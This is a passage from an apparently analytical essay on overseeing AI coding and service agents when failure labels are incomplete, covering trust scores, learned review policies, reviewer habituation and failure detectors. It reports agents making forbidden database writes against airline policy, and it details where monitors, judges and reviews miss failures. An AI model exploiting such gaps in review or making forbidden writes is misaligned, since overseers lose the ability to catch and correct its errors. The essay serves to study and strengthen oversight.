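
The difference between the agents' scores does shrink, however. If the labels caught 40% of both agents' failures, A would score 95.9% and B 94.3%, a gap of 1.6 points instead of the real 4. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 3,000 changes from each agent, compared with about 880 if the labels were perfect. The tiers depend on the agents' scores rather than their ranking, so even a bias that is the same for both agents gives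 them more freedom than their work justifies.

The assumption that the bias is constant is also doubtful. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that a judge's error rates measured on one model apply to another only if the judge makes the same errors on both. Software benchmarks can test this assumption. If weak tests missed the same share of every agent's failures, stronger tests would lower the scores but barely change the ranking.

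*UTBoost* (2025) added test cases to SWE-bench and corrected the program that reads the test results. This changed 24.4% of the ranks on SWE-bench Verified and 40.9% on a smaller version of the benchmark. Seven patches from one agent and three from a close rival had wrongly passed. After the correction, the two agents tied for first place at 53.6%. If those were all the missed failures, the original tests had caught 97.0% of the first agent's failures and 98.7% of the second's, so a small difference in sensitivity can decide which of two nearly equal agents ranks higher.

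*SWE-ABS* (2026) wrote much tougher tests for the same benchmark, and these rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed. The leading agent dropped to fifth, and four of the top five changed rank considerably. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.82, where 1 would mean no change. The original scores were therefore a fair guide to which agents were strong or weak, but a poor guide to which was best. Some of the changes in rank could also come from tests that reject correct patches. *SWE-ABS* found and corrected such tests for 53 of the 500 problems, but may not have found them all.

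### Scores by task type

A single score also mixes easy work with hard work. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, partly from rating each other and partly from honest earlier sales. An agent can earn a misleading score without any such scheme. A company that starts it on small jobs will soon have a long record, but can learn little from it about how the agent handles large ones. It helps to weight each outcome by its value and to keep a separate score for each type of task.

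Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, studied separate trust scores for different kinds of task, using 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps. One agent was best at phone tasks, another at payments and a third at music. Separate scores leave little evidence for each, so Xia and Wang also counted results from related tasks at a reduced weight. Suppose an agent has succeeded on 6 of 10 changes to refund code and 97 of 100 changes to invoice code. Its refund score is 60% based on refund work alone and 93.6% if all the work counts equally. If each invoice task counts as a tenth of a refund task, the score is (6 + 9.7) / (10 + 10), or 78.5%.

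They found that splitting scores and borrowing in this way is worthwhile only when agents differ a lot between skills, there is little evidence, and the skills are related. The gain was small for the real agents, and borrowing at a weight above about a tenth added little accuracy.

The analysis assumes that each recorded outcome is "itself trustworthy" and that the only problem is having too few of them. That is reasonable for AppWorld, where a program checks the result. But companies check some types of work much more closely than others. The next table shows two scores for a hypothetical agent, with a false-alarm rate of 1% for both.

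| Type of work | Sensitivity | Score | Changes that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment code | 0.9 | 93.7% | 94% |
| Monthly reports | 0.1 | 97.7% | 86% |

With a threshold of 95%, the company would keep reviewing the payment code and stop reviewing the reports, which fail more than twice as often. If the company used a combined score instead and reports grew from a fifth of the agent's work to half, the score would rise from 94.5% to 95.7% and pass the threshold, even though the share of sound work would fall from 92.4% to 90%.

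*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that trust in an agent should match its true capabilities, and that work which is hard to verify should go to a highly trusted agent or come with expensive oversight. This agent's score is as high as 97.7% because hardly anyone checks the reports. A company that followed the paper's advice using its own scores would treat that number as grounds for high trust and give the reports to this agent.

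## What does an oversight policy learn from incomplete failure labels?

A company can have software learn from past changes which new ones to review, without computing a trust score. For each type of change, this oversight policy compares the cost of a review with the losses that unreviewed changes of that type have caused, and picks the cheaper option. But it counts only recorded losses, so it underestimates the losses from types of change whose failures go unlabelled and is more likely to leave those changes unreviewed.

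### Review goes where failures are visible

Suppose a review costs 1 unit and catches every failure, while a failure in an unreviewed change costs 20. If a type of change has a true failure rate *p*, skipping review costs 20*p* per change on average, so review costs less whenever *p* is above 5%. The policy has to estimate *p* from the share of unreviewed changes with a failure label. If there are no false alarms, that share is *sp*, where *s* is the sensitivity of the labels.

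The company's agent makes two types of change, and the company has records of both from a trial period without review.

| Type of change | *p* | *s* | Recorded loss per change | True loss per change | Policy's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | 0.10 | 0.4 | 20 × 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.80 | 2.00 | Approve automatically |
| Tested code | 0.06 | 0.9 | 20 × 0.9 × 0.06 = 1.08 | 1.20 | Review |

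Both types of change are worth reviewing, configuration changes more so. But the policy reviews only tested code, because failures in tested code are easier to see. When tested code breaks, an error message often points to the change, while a wrong setting may just make a nightly job skip some customers. In effect, the policy reviews a type of change only if its true failure rate is above 5%/*s*, which is 5.6% for tested code and 12.5% for configuration changes.

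The next table compares the four possible policies over 1,000 changes of each type.

| Policy | Recorded cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 1,880 | 3,200 |
| Review tested code only (the learned policy) | 1,800 | 3,000 |
| Review configuration changes only | 2,080 | 2,200 |
| Review both | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The learned policy has the lowest recorded cost, so a manager who checks it against the company's records will conclude it was the best choice. Reviewing only configuration changes looks like the worst choice in those records, but it would actually cost 800 units less than the learned policy. As with trust scores, more data of the same kind would not correct the mistake.

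Equal sensitivity for both types would not be enough. If the labels also caught 40% of failures in tested code, the recorded loss for tested code would fall to 0.48, and the policy would review neither type.

### How skipping review removes labels

Review also creates labels, because a reviewer who finds a fault leaves a comment, asks for a correction or closes the pull request. Once the policy stops sending a type of change to reviewers, only later outcomes can reveal failures in those changes.

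If reviewers check a randomly chosen share *v* of the changes and catch every failure in them, the recorded failure rate is

*p*[*v* + (1 − *v*)*s*]

For configuration changes, the recorded rate is 4% plus 6% times *v*. The policy keeps reviewing them as long as that rate is above 5%, which means *v* must be above 1/6.

| Share of configuration changes reviewed | Recorded failure rate | Recorded loss per change |
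|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 2.00 |
| Half | 7% | 1.40 |
| One in five | 5.2% | 1.04 |
| One in ten | 4.6% | 0.92 |
| None | 4% | 0.80 |

What the policy learns therefore depends on how much the company reviews at the start. Suppose the agent's true failure rate on configuration changes stays at 10%. While the company reviews every change, the recorded rate is also 10%, and the policy continues the reviews. Then several reviewers leave, and for three months the company checks only one change in ten. The recorded rate falls to 4.6%, and the policy stops reviewing configuration changes altogether. By the time the company hires new reviewers, the recorded rate is 4%, so the policy doesn't assign them any configuration changes to review.

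Tested code doesn't have this problem, because later outcomes reveal most of its failures. Its recorded failure rate stays at 5.4% even with no review. A serious outage would probably also make people restore review of configuration changes, whatever the policy recommended. The loop is most dangerous when failures are individually small or hard to trace.

The company can break the loop by reviewing a random sample of changes, as random audits do, and estimating the failure rate from that sample alone. If 10% of all changes fail, about 10% of the reviewed changes will have failed too, even if reviewers check only one change in ten. If reviewers instead chose the changes that looked riskiest, their estimate would be too high.

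### Three theories of missing labels

Statisticians and computer scientists studied missing labels long before companies used coding agents. Their methods rest on assumptions that agent oversight often breaks.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes a problem with training programs on the outcomes of judges' decisions. When a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court finds out whether he comes back. If the judge jails him, nobody learns whether he would have. A program trained on released defendants therefore learns only from people whom judges considered safe. The judges may have relied partly on things missing from the data, such as how a defendant behaved in court.

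The remedy they proposed, contraction, uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose one judge releases 90% of defendants and another releases 80%. Researchers start with the people the lenient judge released and let the program jail more of them until only 80% of her defendants remain free. They then compare how many of those still free failed to return to court with the number for the stricter judge. The comparison is fair if courts assign cases to judges at random and correctly record what released defendants do. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018) applied this reasoning to bail decisions in New York City. Its simulations suggested that an algorithm could cut failures such as missed court dates by up to about a quarter without jailing more people.

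In bail decisions, the harm occurs among released defendants, and the court records what they do, including missed court dates. In a company, the harm occurs among unreviewed changes, where records are poorest, and a wrong setting may not appear in any record. Contraction also needs random assignment, which is rare in code review because a pull request usually goes to someone who knows that part of the code.

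In *Apple Tasting* (2000), Helmbold, Littlestone and Long studied a learner that gets feedback on only one of its two choices. The learner looks at one apple at a time and accepts or rejects it. It tastes only the apples it accepts, so it never finds out whether a rejected apple was good. Suppose most green apples are good, but the first few it tastes are bad. If it then rejects all green apples, it will never discover its mistake. To limit its mistakes, it must sometimes taste an apple that it expects to be bad.

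For a company, tasting corresponds to review. In the apple model, a taste always reveals the truth, whereas a reviewer can miss a fault. A rejected apple also produces no feedback, but the company records an unreviewed change as a success if nobody complains. After 1,000 unreviewed configuration changes, the record has 40 failures and 960 successes. An algorithm that explores only where it has little data will not select more of these changes for review, because it already has 1,000 results for them.

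*MARGIN* (Armstrong, 2026) measures how much one-sided feedback can worsen calibration even when every label is correct. In the experiment, a coordinator compared nine language models' answers to the same programming problem and used past results to correct each model's stated confidence. The calibration error is the average gap between the corrected confidence and the share of answers that were right. It was 13.1 points when the coordinator learned whether each of the nine answers was right. The error rose to 46.6 points when it learned only about the model with the highest corrected confidence, because the coordinator rarely got new evidence about the others. For five competing methods, the error rose by 19 to 40 points. The experiment replayed recorded answers and involved no review of agents' changes, so the size of the effect may not carry over to such reviews.

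**Positive and unlabelled cases.** Elkan and Noto considered data in which some positive cases have a label and everything else has none, in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, from 2008. For a company, the positive cases are failures. The method treats a change without a failure label as unknown instead of counting it as a success, which is a clear improvement. It assumes that every failure has the same chance *c* of getting a label, whatever kind of change it is. Then

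P(labelled | features) = *c* × P(failed | features)

so dividing by *c* gives the true failure rate. Sound changes must also never get a failure label. The unchecked later-fix rule, with its false-alarm rate of about 19%, would break that assumption badly.

In the example, a failure's chance of being labeled is 0.4 for configuration changes and 0.9 for tested code. With 1,000 changes of each type, 94 of the 160 failures get a label, or 59%. If the company somehow knew this average and used it as *c*, it would estimate failure rates of 6.8% for configuration changes and 9.2% for tested code. Both are above 5%, so it would correctly review both. But if it had time to review only one type, it would still choose tested code, which actually fails less often.

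Estimating *c* is also difficult. Elkan and Noto's main method is to train a model to predict which cases have a label, then average its predictions over the labelled cases. This works if the features leave almost no doubt about which cases are positive, but the type of change is a much weaker clue. In the example, the method would estimate *c* at 0.048, giving tested code an impossible failure rate of 112%. More detailed features would help only if they could nearly always distinguish a failed change from a sound one.

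### How much review there is to learn from

In public projects, people often leave no sign of having checked an agent's changes. If the same is true at the company, review may not supply many labels.

*Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) studied merged pull requests from June and July 2025 in GitHub repositories with more than 100 stars. It counted a merge as silent if nobody except the author had commented on or reviewed the pull request, ignoring automated messages. In a newer version of the AIDev dataset, 79.27% of agent pull requests merged silently, compared with 49.01% in a second dataset, MOSAIC-3M.

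Codex accounts for much of the difference, with 90.2% of the silent merges in AIDev. For the other agents, the silent-merge rate works out to roughly 35%. The 79.27% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often people skip reviewing agents' work in general.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) used the earlier version of AIDev and included unmerged pull requests. Of 33,596 agent pull requests, 61.38% had no recorded review, and 84.0% had either none or reviews only by other agents. In repositories with both agent and human pull requests, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agent ones and only slightly more of the human ones (30.8%). *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports similar figures when every project counts equally. On average, a project merged 34.5% of its agent pull requests and 30.5% of its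 human ones with no human review.

The gap is wider among outside contributors, who have no formal role in the project. Soualhi and Suleiman found that, among these contributors' merged pull requests, someone else had reviewed 82.7% of those written by humans and 63.6% of those written by agents. After they adjusted for size, tests and the project's popularity, the odds of review were 63.7% lower for agents. Some projects are much stricter with agents. In the five repositories that *Merged, Not Measured* examined, maintainers merged only 12% of agent pull requests that nobody else had approved, compared with 61% of human pull requests without such approval.

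The absence of comments doesn't prove that nobody looked, because a maintainer can inspect a change without writing anything, as Duma and colleagues point out. The developer who gave the agent its task may also have read the code before opening the pull request, and *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* suggests that this person could count as an independent reviewer. But *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes of creation, which is enough time to read a small change but hardly enough for a large one. A learning policy cannot distinguish a careful reading that finds nothing from no reading at all, because both leave the same record.

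A recorded review may not be human either. In the open-source project crewAI, 220 of 283 agent pull requests had a comment from a maintainer's account saying that a crew of AI agents had done the review. *Merged, Not Measured* found no other outside comment on 162 of them. One performance fix by Devin got such a comment two minutes after it was opened. No approval followed, and Devin closed the pull request eight days later for inactivity. The merge rule counts this as a failure, though there is no sign that a person ever judged the code.

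Even a person's review comment may contain no judgment. In the repositories with both agent and human pull requests, Duma and colleagues classed 25.9% of human review comments on agent pull requests as instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% on human pull requests.

Riskier changes also don't reliably get more attention. Soualhi and Suleiman compared pull requests that changed only application code with similar ones that also changed deployment infrastructure, such as build and release scripts. Infrastructure changes resemble the configuration changes in the example. In AIDev, the share of silent merges fell slightly when agents also changed infrastructure, from 47.2% to 43.1%. In MOSAIC-3M, it rose from 42.5% to 56.2%, though with only 80 matched pairs this could be chance (p = 0.052).

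### Reviewers who approve more over time

A policy that learns from reviewers' decisions also needs those decisions to keep the same meaning over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested this using 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. The reviews covered about seven months of 2025.

| Measure | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
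|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Approval rose by 14.5 points, and line comments fell by 22%. Comparing the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews gives a smaller rise in approval, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Approval rose among 52% of reviewers and fell among 28%. Of the individual agents, only Copilot had a clear increase in approval, of 9.1 points.

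Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which people inspect less after many uneventful reviews. The typical agent pull request did not get smaller, so the later ones were probably not just easier. Reviewers in the same repositories also became less likely to approve human pull requests, so they had not become more lenient in general. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues attribute to longer queues rather than more time spent reading.

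The researchers acknowledge a serious alternative explanation, which is that the agents received updates during 2025 and may have improved. If so, reviewers were right to approve more often. The researchers had no direct measure of code quality to check this. The drop in comments doesn't show which explanation is correct, because better code would also lead to more approvals, and reviewers normally write less when they approve a change than when they ask for corrections.

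The same ambiguity affects a policy trained on these records. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of faulty configuration changes in January and 60% in July, while the agent still fails one time in ten. The recorded failure rate falls from 9% to 6%. Reviewers would also have recorded 6% in July if they had still caught 90% of failures and the agent's failure rate had fallen to 6.7%. If they later caught fewer than half of the failures, the recorded rate would drop below 5%. A policy that counted only recorded failures and required review at 5% or above would then stop asking for it, even though the agent had not improved.

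Methods that learn when to pass a decision to a person have a similar weakness. Henrique and Santos (2025) note in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* that learning to defer, a well-known method of this kind, treats the person's behaviour as largely fixed. The approval rates that Yu and colleagues measured are hard to reconcile with that assumption.

### Tests of learned and fixed policies

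The silent merges and rising approval rates come from real projects. The feedback loop follows from arithmetic and theory, but the studies described here did not observe it in a live review process. The published systems below were tested on old records or in simulations, though companies may use learned review policies without publishing the results.

Henrique and Santos built an indicator that advises a team when to trust a human's or an AI's opinion. It uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options, receives a reward and adjusts its choices to the circumstances. One version, LinUCB, gives each option the score

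**θ**ᵀ**x** + √(**x**ᵀ**A**⁻¹**x**)

Here **x** describes the current case, **θ** contains the weights learned so far, and **A** grows with every outcome observed for that option. The first term is the expected reward, and the second is an uncertainty bonus that makes the algorithm try options it has little data on.

They replayed data from three earlier experiments, in which people predicted the results of speed dates, estimated whether defendants would break their release terms, or diagnosed growths in the colon. They report that the indicator raised rewards by 10% to 38%. In the colon data, the best version earned about 7,858 points out of a possible 8,619, while the doctors had earned 5,979 with an AI's help. But a different algorithm did best on each dataset, and a company would have to choose one without knowing which that would be. The worst algorithm on the colon data earned only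 4,380 points.

The researchers knew the right answer in every case, so they could reward the indicator correctly for any choice. Henrique and Santos acknowledge that their method assumes immediate and accurate outcomes, and that real rewards may be late, noisy or missing. Code review has all these problems. The uncertainty bonus would not solve them, because it shrinks as outcomes accumulate, even if many are failures recorded as successes.

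In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) used rules, rather than a learned policy, to decide which actions could skip review, and tested them. Their system requires a recorded approval before an agent can take an irreversible action, such as merging code. The approval can come from a person, from an earlier decision about an identical case, or from a rule that covers a defined group of cases. The rule for code approved changes that touched only documentation, and the rule for machine translations approved short passages on low-risk topics if they passed checks of terminology and structure.

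They replayed these options on 33,056 agent pull requests from AIDev and 236,532 translated passages from Wikipedia's translation tool. They then counted how often the result differed from the recorded human decision.

| Records | Options in use | Reviews skipped | Disagreement, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | Reused decisions | 0.9% | 0.04% |
| Pull requests | Reused decisions and rule | 8.5% | 0.1% |
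| Translations | Reused decisions | 16.8% | 5.3% |
| Translations | Reused decisions and rule | 25.0% | 10.6% |

For pull requests, the result differed from the human decision in about 1% of the skipped reviews. But the translation rule skipped a further 8.2% of reviews and added 5.2 percentage points of disagreement, so people had made a different decision in roughly 63% of the cases it newly approved. Many of the edits the researchers could classify made the text more fluent or moved phrases, changes that the rule's checks could not detect.

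Bindschaedler and colleagues stress that disagreement measures departure from the recorded decision, not error. This matters most for the pull requests, because most of those in AIDev had no recorded review. Some of the documentation rule's agreement is therefore probably with merges that nobody examined. Translators, however, edit the machine's draft before publishing it, so their corrections are in the data. The documentation rule may be much safer than the translation rule, but its low disagreement is weaker evidence of that than it appears.

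Their design partly allows for this, because authorising a new rule takes more than a good record. The company must also state which changes the rule covers, which failures its checks cannot detect and how to reverse a mistake. For example, changes to passwords, encryption or deployment scripts would remain outside the documentation rule no matter how often reviewers had approved them.

*TrustChain-Review* (Naserameri, 2026) uses fixed rules rather than a learned policy to decide how strictly to review AI-assisted code. The framework estimates the risk of each change and applies either basic checks or a stricter process that records evidence about the review. Naserameri considered reinforcement learning, which would adjust the checks through trial and feedback, but decided against it because incomplete or manipulated evidence can lead to poor policies. His data contained code changes and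 review comments but no records of defects found after a merge. In simulations, applying the strict process to every change detected the largest number of careless and malicious reviews. Applying it only to riskier changes used fewer resources but detected fewer of these reviews.

A fixed rule that sends every configuration change to a reviewer will keep doing so no matter how few failures are recorded, so it isn't subject to the feedback loop. But if the person who writes the rule uses the company's failure labels to decide which changes are risky, she will exempt configuration changes for the same reason the learned policy did.

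## How can missed failures be found and allowed for?

Fixed rules and learned policies both depend on failure labels. A company can improve its labels with better detectors, such as inverse-patch overlap, which finds undocumented reversals. But the company can't tell from a detector's results how many failures it missed, so it also has to estimate that number.

### Programs that fail without raising an alarm

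Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, tested whether agents can write their own failure detectors. The agents wrote programs that carry out a task without calling a language model at every step, and improved them over many trial runs. In some versions of the experiment, the researchers also told the agents to include checks on whatever the program's rules relied on. OpenAI's Codex wrote the programs used for the main results.

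The researchers then ran each finished program in an altered environment where the task was still possible. They counted a program as failing if it kept less than half its original performance. They compared the program's own checks with an outcome rule, which raises an alarm when the successes in a run fall below half the program's normal average. They also tried a general monitor, which records the normal range of many statistics over 20 ordinary runs and raises an alarm when a later run falls outside those ranges.

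| Environment | Failures | Missed by own checks | Missed by outcome rule | Missed by general monitor | General monitor's needless alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (arcade game) | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% | 69% |
| Kangaroo (arcade game) | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% | 58% |
| Service autoscaling (adjusting computing capacity) | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% | 52% |
| AppWorld (daily report from several apps) | 28 | 89% | Not available | 61% | 40% |
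| Craftax (survival game) | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% | 100% |

The last column shows how often the monitor raised an alarm when the program still worked after the change. The general monitor detects changes whether or not they do harm. The outcome rule raised needless alarms in at most 11% of cases where the program still worked.

The outcome rule misses few failures partly because the rule and the definition of failure both use half of normal performance as the cutoff. A more informative result is that the agents did not write such a rule themselves. In Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers, and one Codex program checked that the number of divers on board rose by one each time the submarine reached a diver. When the researchers made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached one and rescues fell to zero, but the program raised no alarm because the check never ran.

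In AppWorld, the program compiles a report from several apps and cannot observe whether the report is correct, so a rule had no outcome to use. The company's list of unpaid invoices has the same problem. The general monitor missed 61% of the AppWorld failures because it does not record the formats, identities and nested data that the changes affected.

Codex's checks missed far fewer failures when Cao and colleagues added a paragraph to its instructions explaining that only a broken check would call the agent back. In new programs, the share missed fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld, where the new checks compared the answers to independent requests. Three open models given the same paragraph in AppWorld still missed 84% to 100% of failures.

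Detection mattered more than repair. When the researchers called Codex back without saying what had changed, it repaired 69 of 77 failures that had raised no alarm in Seaquest, all 37 in service autoscaling and all 55 in AppWorld. They also replayed ten-day Seaquest deployments in which the environment changed before the fourth day. Failing programs delivered 35% of their normal output when nothing called the agent, 46% when their own checks called it, and 81% when the general monitor did. With the programs' own checks still in place, replacing the agent with a perfect repairer added only one percentage point.

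The exact miss rates are uncertain. Five of the changes caused 187 of the 295 Seaquest failures, including those of programs without checks, and the 95% interval for the 52% runs from 32% to 71%. The experiment also concerns programs that collapse after a sudden change. If the share of an agent's changes that are sound falls only from 95% to 85%, the outcome rule does not detect the decline, because the agent's successes stay far above half of normal.

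### Expected relations between a tool call and its result

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes software that checks individual tool results for faults. The software learns from records of clean runs which relations always held between a tool call and its result. For example, a request for order 512 should return order 512, a price should be above zero, and an order's status should come from a short list. If a later result breaks a relation, the software attaches a note that names the problem and lists other tools the agent could try. The agent decides what to do next.

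On difficult tasks from ToolMaze, a benchmark that corrupts tool results, the method flagged 79.6% of the silent faults and wrongly flagged 1.39% of the clean results. Across four models, the notes raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1%, but most tasks still failed. The gain seems to have come from the list of other tools in the notes, since a note without the list did not help.

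When few tool results are wrong, even a false-alarm rate of 1.39% can mean that most flags are false alarms. If 10 of 10,000 tool results are wrong, the method would flag about 8 of them and 139 correct ones.

Detection also got worse when the faults came from outside the benchmark. The researchers based new faults on the incidents Wu had recorded in a personal assistant, and the person who wrote them had not seen which relations the software could learn. The software flagged about 46% of these faults. In one of the two sets of runs, it caught 25 of 30 faults that affected structured values such as prices, but only 6 of 27 hidden in plausible text. Wrong values spread further in about a fifth of the runs where the researchers could trace them, and about two-thirds of those runs still passed the benchmark's final check.

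A relation therefore has to cover a property that the failure would change. Requiring the total of unpaid invoices to match the ledger would reveal that foreign customers were missing, but requiring only that the total be positive would not.

### Checking whether a write took place

For a customer-service agent, the riskiest step is often a write, an action that changes a database, such as cancelling a booking. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) studied 2,160 simulated conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail service. A language-model judge read each transcript and decided whether the agent had succeeded. A much simpler check compared whether the task called for a write with whether one took place.

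When the judge assessed a conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, on only 56.2% of conversations. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed.

Two people also labelled 120 of the conversations by hand. They found 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden write, such as cancelling a reservation against the airline's policy. The judge, based on the small model GPT-4.1-mini, passed 10 or 11 of these, depending on how much of the transcript and policy it was given. Im then tried a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

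| Method | Forbidden writes caught, of 11 | Wrong decisions about writes caught, of 53 | Fully correct conversations failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy | 5 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 11 | 51 | 40 |
| Check on writes | 11 | 24 | 2 |

Giving the stronger judge the policy made it catch nearly every wrong decision, but the judge also marked most of the entirely correct conversations as failures.

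The simple check's perfect score on forbidden writes means little, because Im counted a write as forbidden only if the benchmark did not expect one, which is the condition the check tests. The 53 wrong decisions are a fairer test. The check caught 24 of them, made up of the 11 forbidden writes and 13 cases in which the agent failed to make a required write. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the agent made a required write but got the content or timing wrong. The check would therefore miss a refund of the wrong amount, though it would flag a refund to a customer who was not owed one.

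Somebody also has to specify when a write is due. The benchmark supplied this for each task. In a real refund case, it depends on whether the customer is eligible, so the company would have to establish eligibility independently of the agent.

### When a weaker model can review a patch

A company might want a cheap model to review an expensive agent's code. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, tested six reviewing models on 122 attempts by a GPT-5.4 agent to solve coding problems. Official tests had marked 90 of them defective. Omissions were the most common defect in the larger collection, and they are hard to see in a list of changed lines. In one case the agent was supposed to make a function accept only true or false, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to true, so the new code still accepted 1.

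The models first received an organised summary of the changes and possible gaps, which nobody had checked independently. With this summary, an 8-billion-parameter model rejected 70% of the defective attempts and 75% of the acceptable ones, so its verdicts did not help to tell them apart. When it also received the results of the official tests, it rejected 98% of the defective attempts and none of the acceptable ones. But those tests also defined which attempts were defective, so the model only had to repeat their results. Guo and colleagues present this as an upper limit, since a company has no official tests for new work.

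They therefore built a version that doesn't need official tests. It rejects attempts that changed no code or introduced an error that static analysis can find without running the program. It then has a model write a test for the requested behaviour, and keeps the test only if it fails on the original code. The agent's patch passes or fails on that test. If there is no usable test, the 8-billion-parameter model decides or abstains.

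On 121 attempts, this sequence rejected 76% of the defective ones but also 66% of the acceptable ones. Of the 21 wrong rejections, 19 came from the small model after the automatic checks had not settled the case. Of the patches that failed their generated test, 82% were defective, but only 30% of those that passed were acceptable, barely above the 26% rate for all attempts. A company should therefore not treat one passing generated test as evidence that a patch is sound.

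Poor detectors can still help a company decide which runs to review. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, compared a model's internal activations with those from successful runs. This comparison detected silent failures with an AUC of 0.787, against 0.640 for transcript length. A language-model judge scored 0.433, no better than chance. For runs without even a tool error, the AUC from activations fell to 0.624. They recommend using such a monitor to rank runs for review, because most of its alarms will be false when failures are rare.

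The method needs access to the model's internals and a set of runs known to be successful. If the company picks that set using its own labels, the set will include some hidden failures, and the monitor will classify similar failures as normal.

### Auditing changes labelled as successes

The most direct way to estimate the missed failures is to closely examine a random sample of the tasks labelled as successes. The auditor reads the original request, runs the old and new code on the same input, or compares a report with the ledger. This can reveal failures that nobody corrected or complained about.

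In the earlier example of 1,000 changes, the rule labelled 951 as successes, and 60 of those (6.3%) were hidden failures. An audit of 200 would find about 13 of them. The 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.063 × 0.937 / 200) = 0.034

or 3.4 percentage points. The company would therefore estimate that between 2.9% and 9.7% of its labelled successes are hidden failures, or roughly 28 to 92 changes.

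Suppose the company also checks all 49 labelled failures and confirms 40. Its estimate of the total is then 100 failures, with a range of 68 to 132. The rule's estimated sensitivity is 40/100, or 0.4, but it could be from 0.30 to 0.59. Despite this imprecision, the company can decide not to waive review, because even with only 68 failures, 93.2% of the agent's changes would be sound, which is below the 95% it requires.

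Halving the margin of error requires a sample four times as large. Rare failures are easy to miss. If 0.5% of labelled successes were hidden failures, an audit of 200 successes would have a 37% chance of finding none. Finding none in that audit can rule out rates above about 1.5%, but it can't show that the rate is zero.

A random sample is a poor way to test a new detector, because it contains so few failures. In Jarmak's example, 20 of 1,000 items are defects. A random sample of 100 would contain about two, so missing one would change the detector's measured sensitivity by 50 percentage points. She recommends including more of the rare cases in the test, then reweighting the results to match their real frequency.

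### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An audit describes the changes it sampled. To estimate the failure rate in later work without another audit, the company can reuse the sensitivity *s* and false-alarm rate *f* from the first one. The observed failure rate is *q* = *f* + (*s* − *f*)*p*, so the true rate is

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* describes how to estimate *s* and *f* from a calibration set, a group of cases for which both the label and the right answer are known. In the running example,

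*p* = (0.049 − 0.01) / (0.4 − 0.01) = 0.039 / 0.39 = 0.10

which recovers the true failure rate of 10%. For the changes that the company has just audited, the formula only repeats the direct count of 100 failures in 1,000. It becomes useful for the next thousand, provided that *s* and *f* have not changed.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that *s* must be larger than *f*. If they are equal, the labels carry no information about failure and the formula divides by zero. If they are close, small errors in estimating them cause large errors in the estimated failure rate. Throughout the next table, the agent fails 10% of the time and the true false-alarm rate is 1%, but the company may have estimated it as 2%.

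| Sensitivity | Observed failure rate | Corrected rate with *f* = 1% | Corrected rate with *f* = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.9% | 10% | 7.6% |
| 0.2 | 2.9% | 10% | 5.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 10% | −1.3% |

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* cites a result that the variance of the estimate grows in proportion to 1/(*s* − *f*)². Halving the difference between *s* and *f* therefore doubles the standard error. For the patch-review sequence that Guo and colleagues built, the difference was about 0.10 (0.76 − 0.66), so the correction would multiply any error in *q* by about ten.

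*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a judge of film and product recommendations. For the film data, it estimated the judge's specificity (1 − *f*) from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were impossible because they were below zero. The paper kept the uncorrected rates as its main result.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such negative estimates to zero. It also calculates intervals by resampling the data, the sensitivity and the specificity 10,000 times. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides code for the corrected estimate and its confidence interval.

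A corrected failure rate can be zero even when failures occurred, because the correction only rescales the judge's flags. In one batch of conversations in *Catching One in Five*, the judge flagged nothing, so the correction could not recover any of the 23 defects that human reviewers confirmed.

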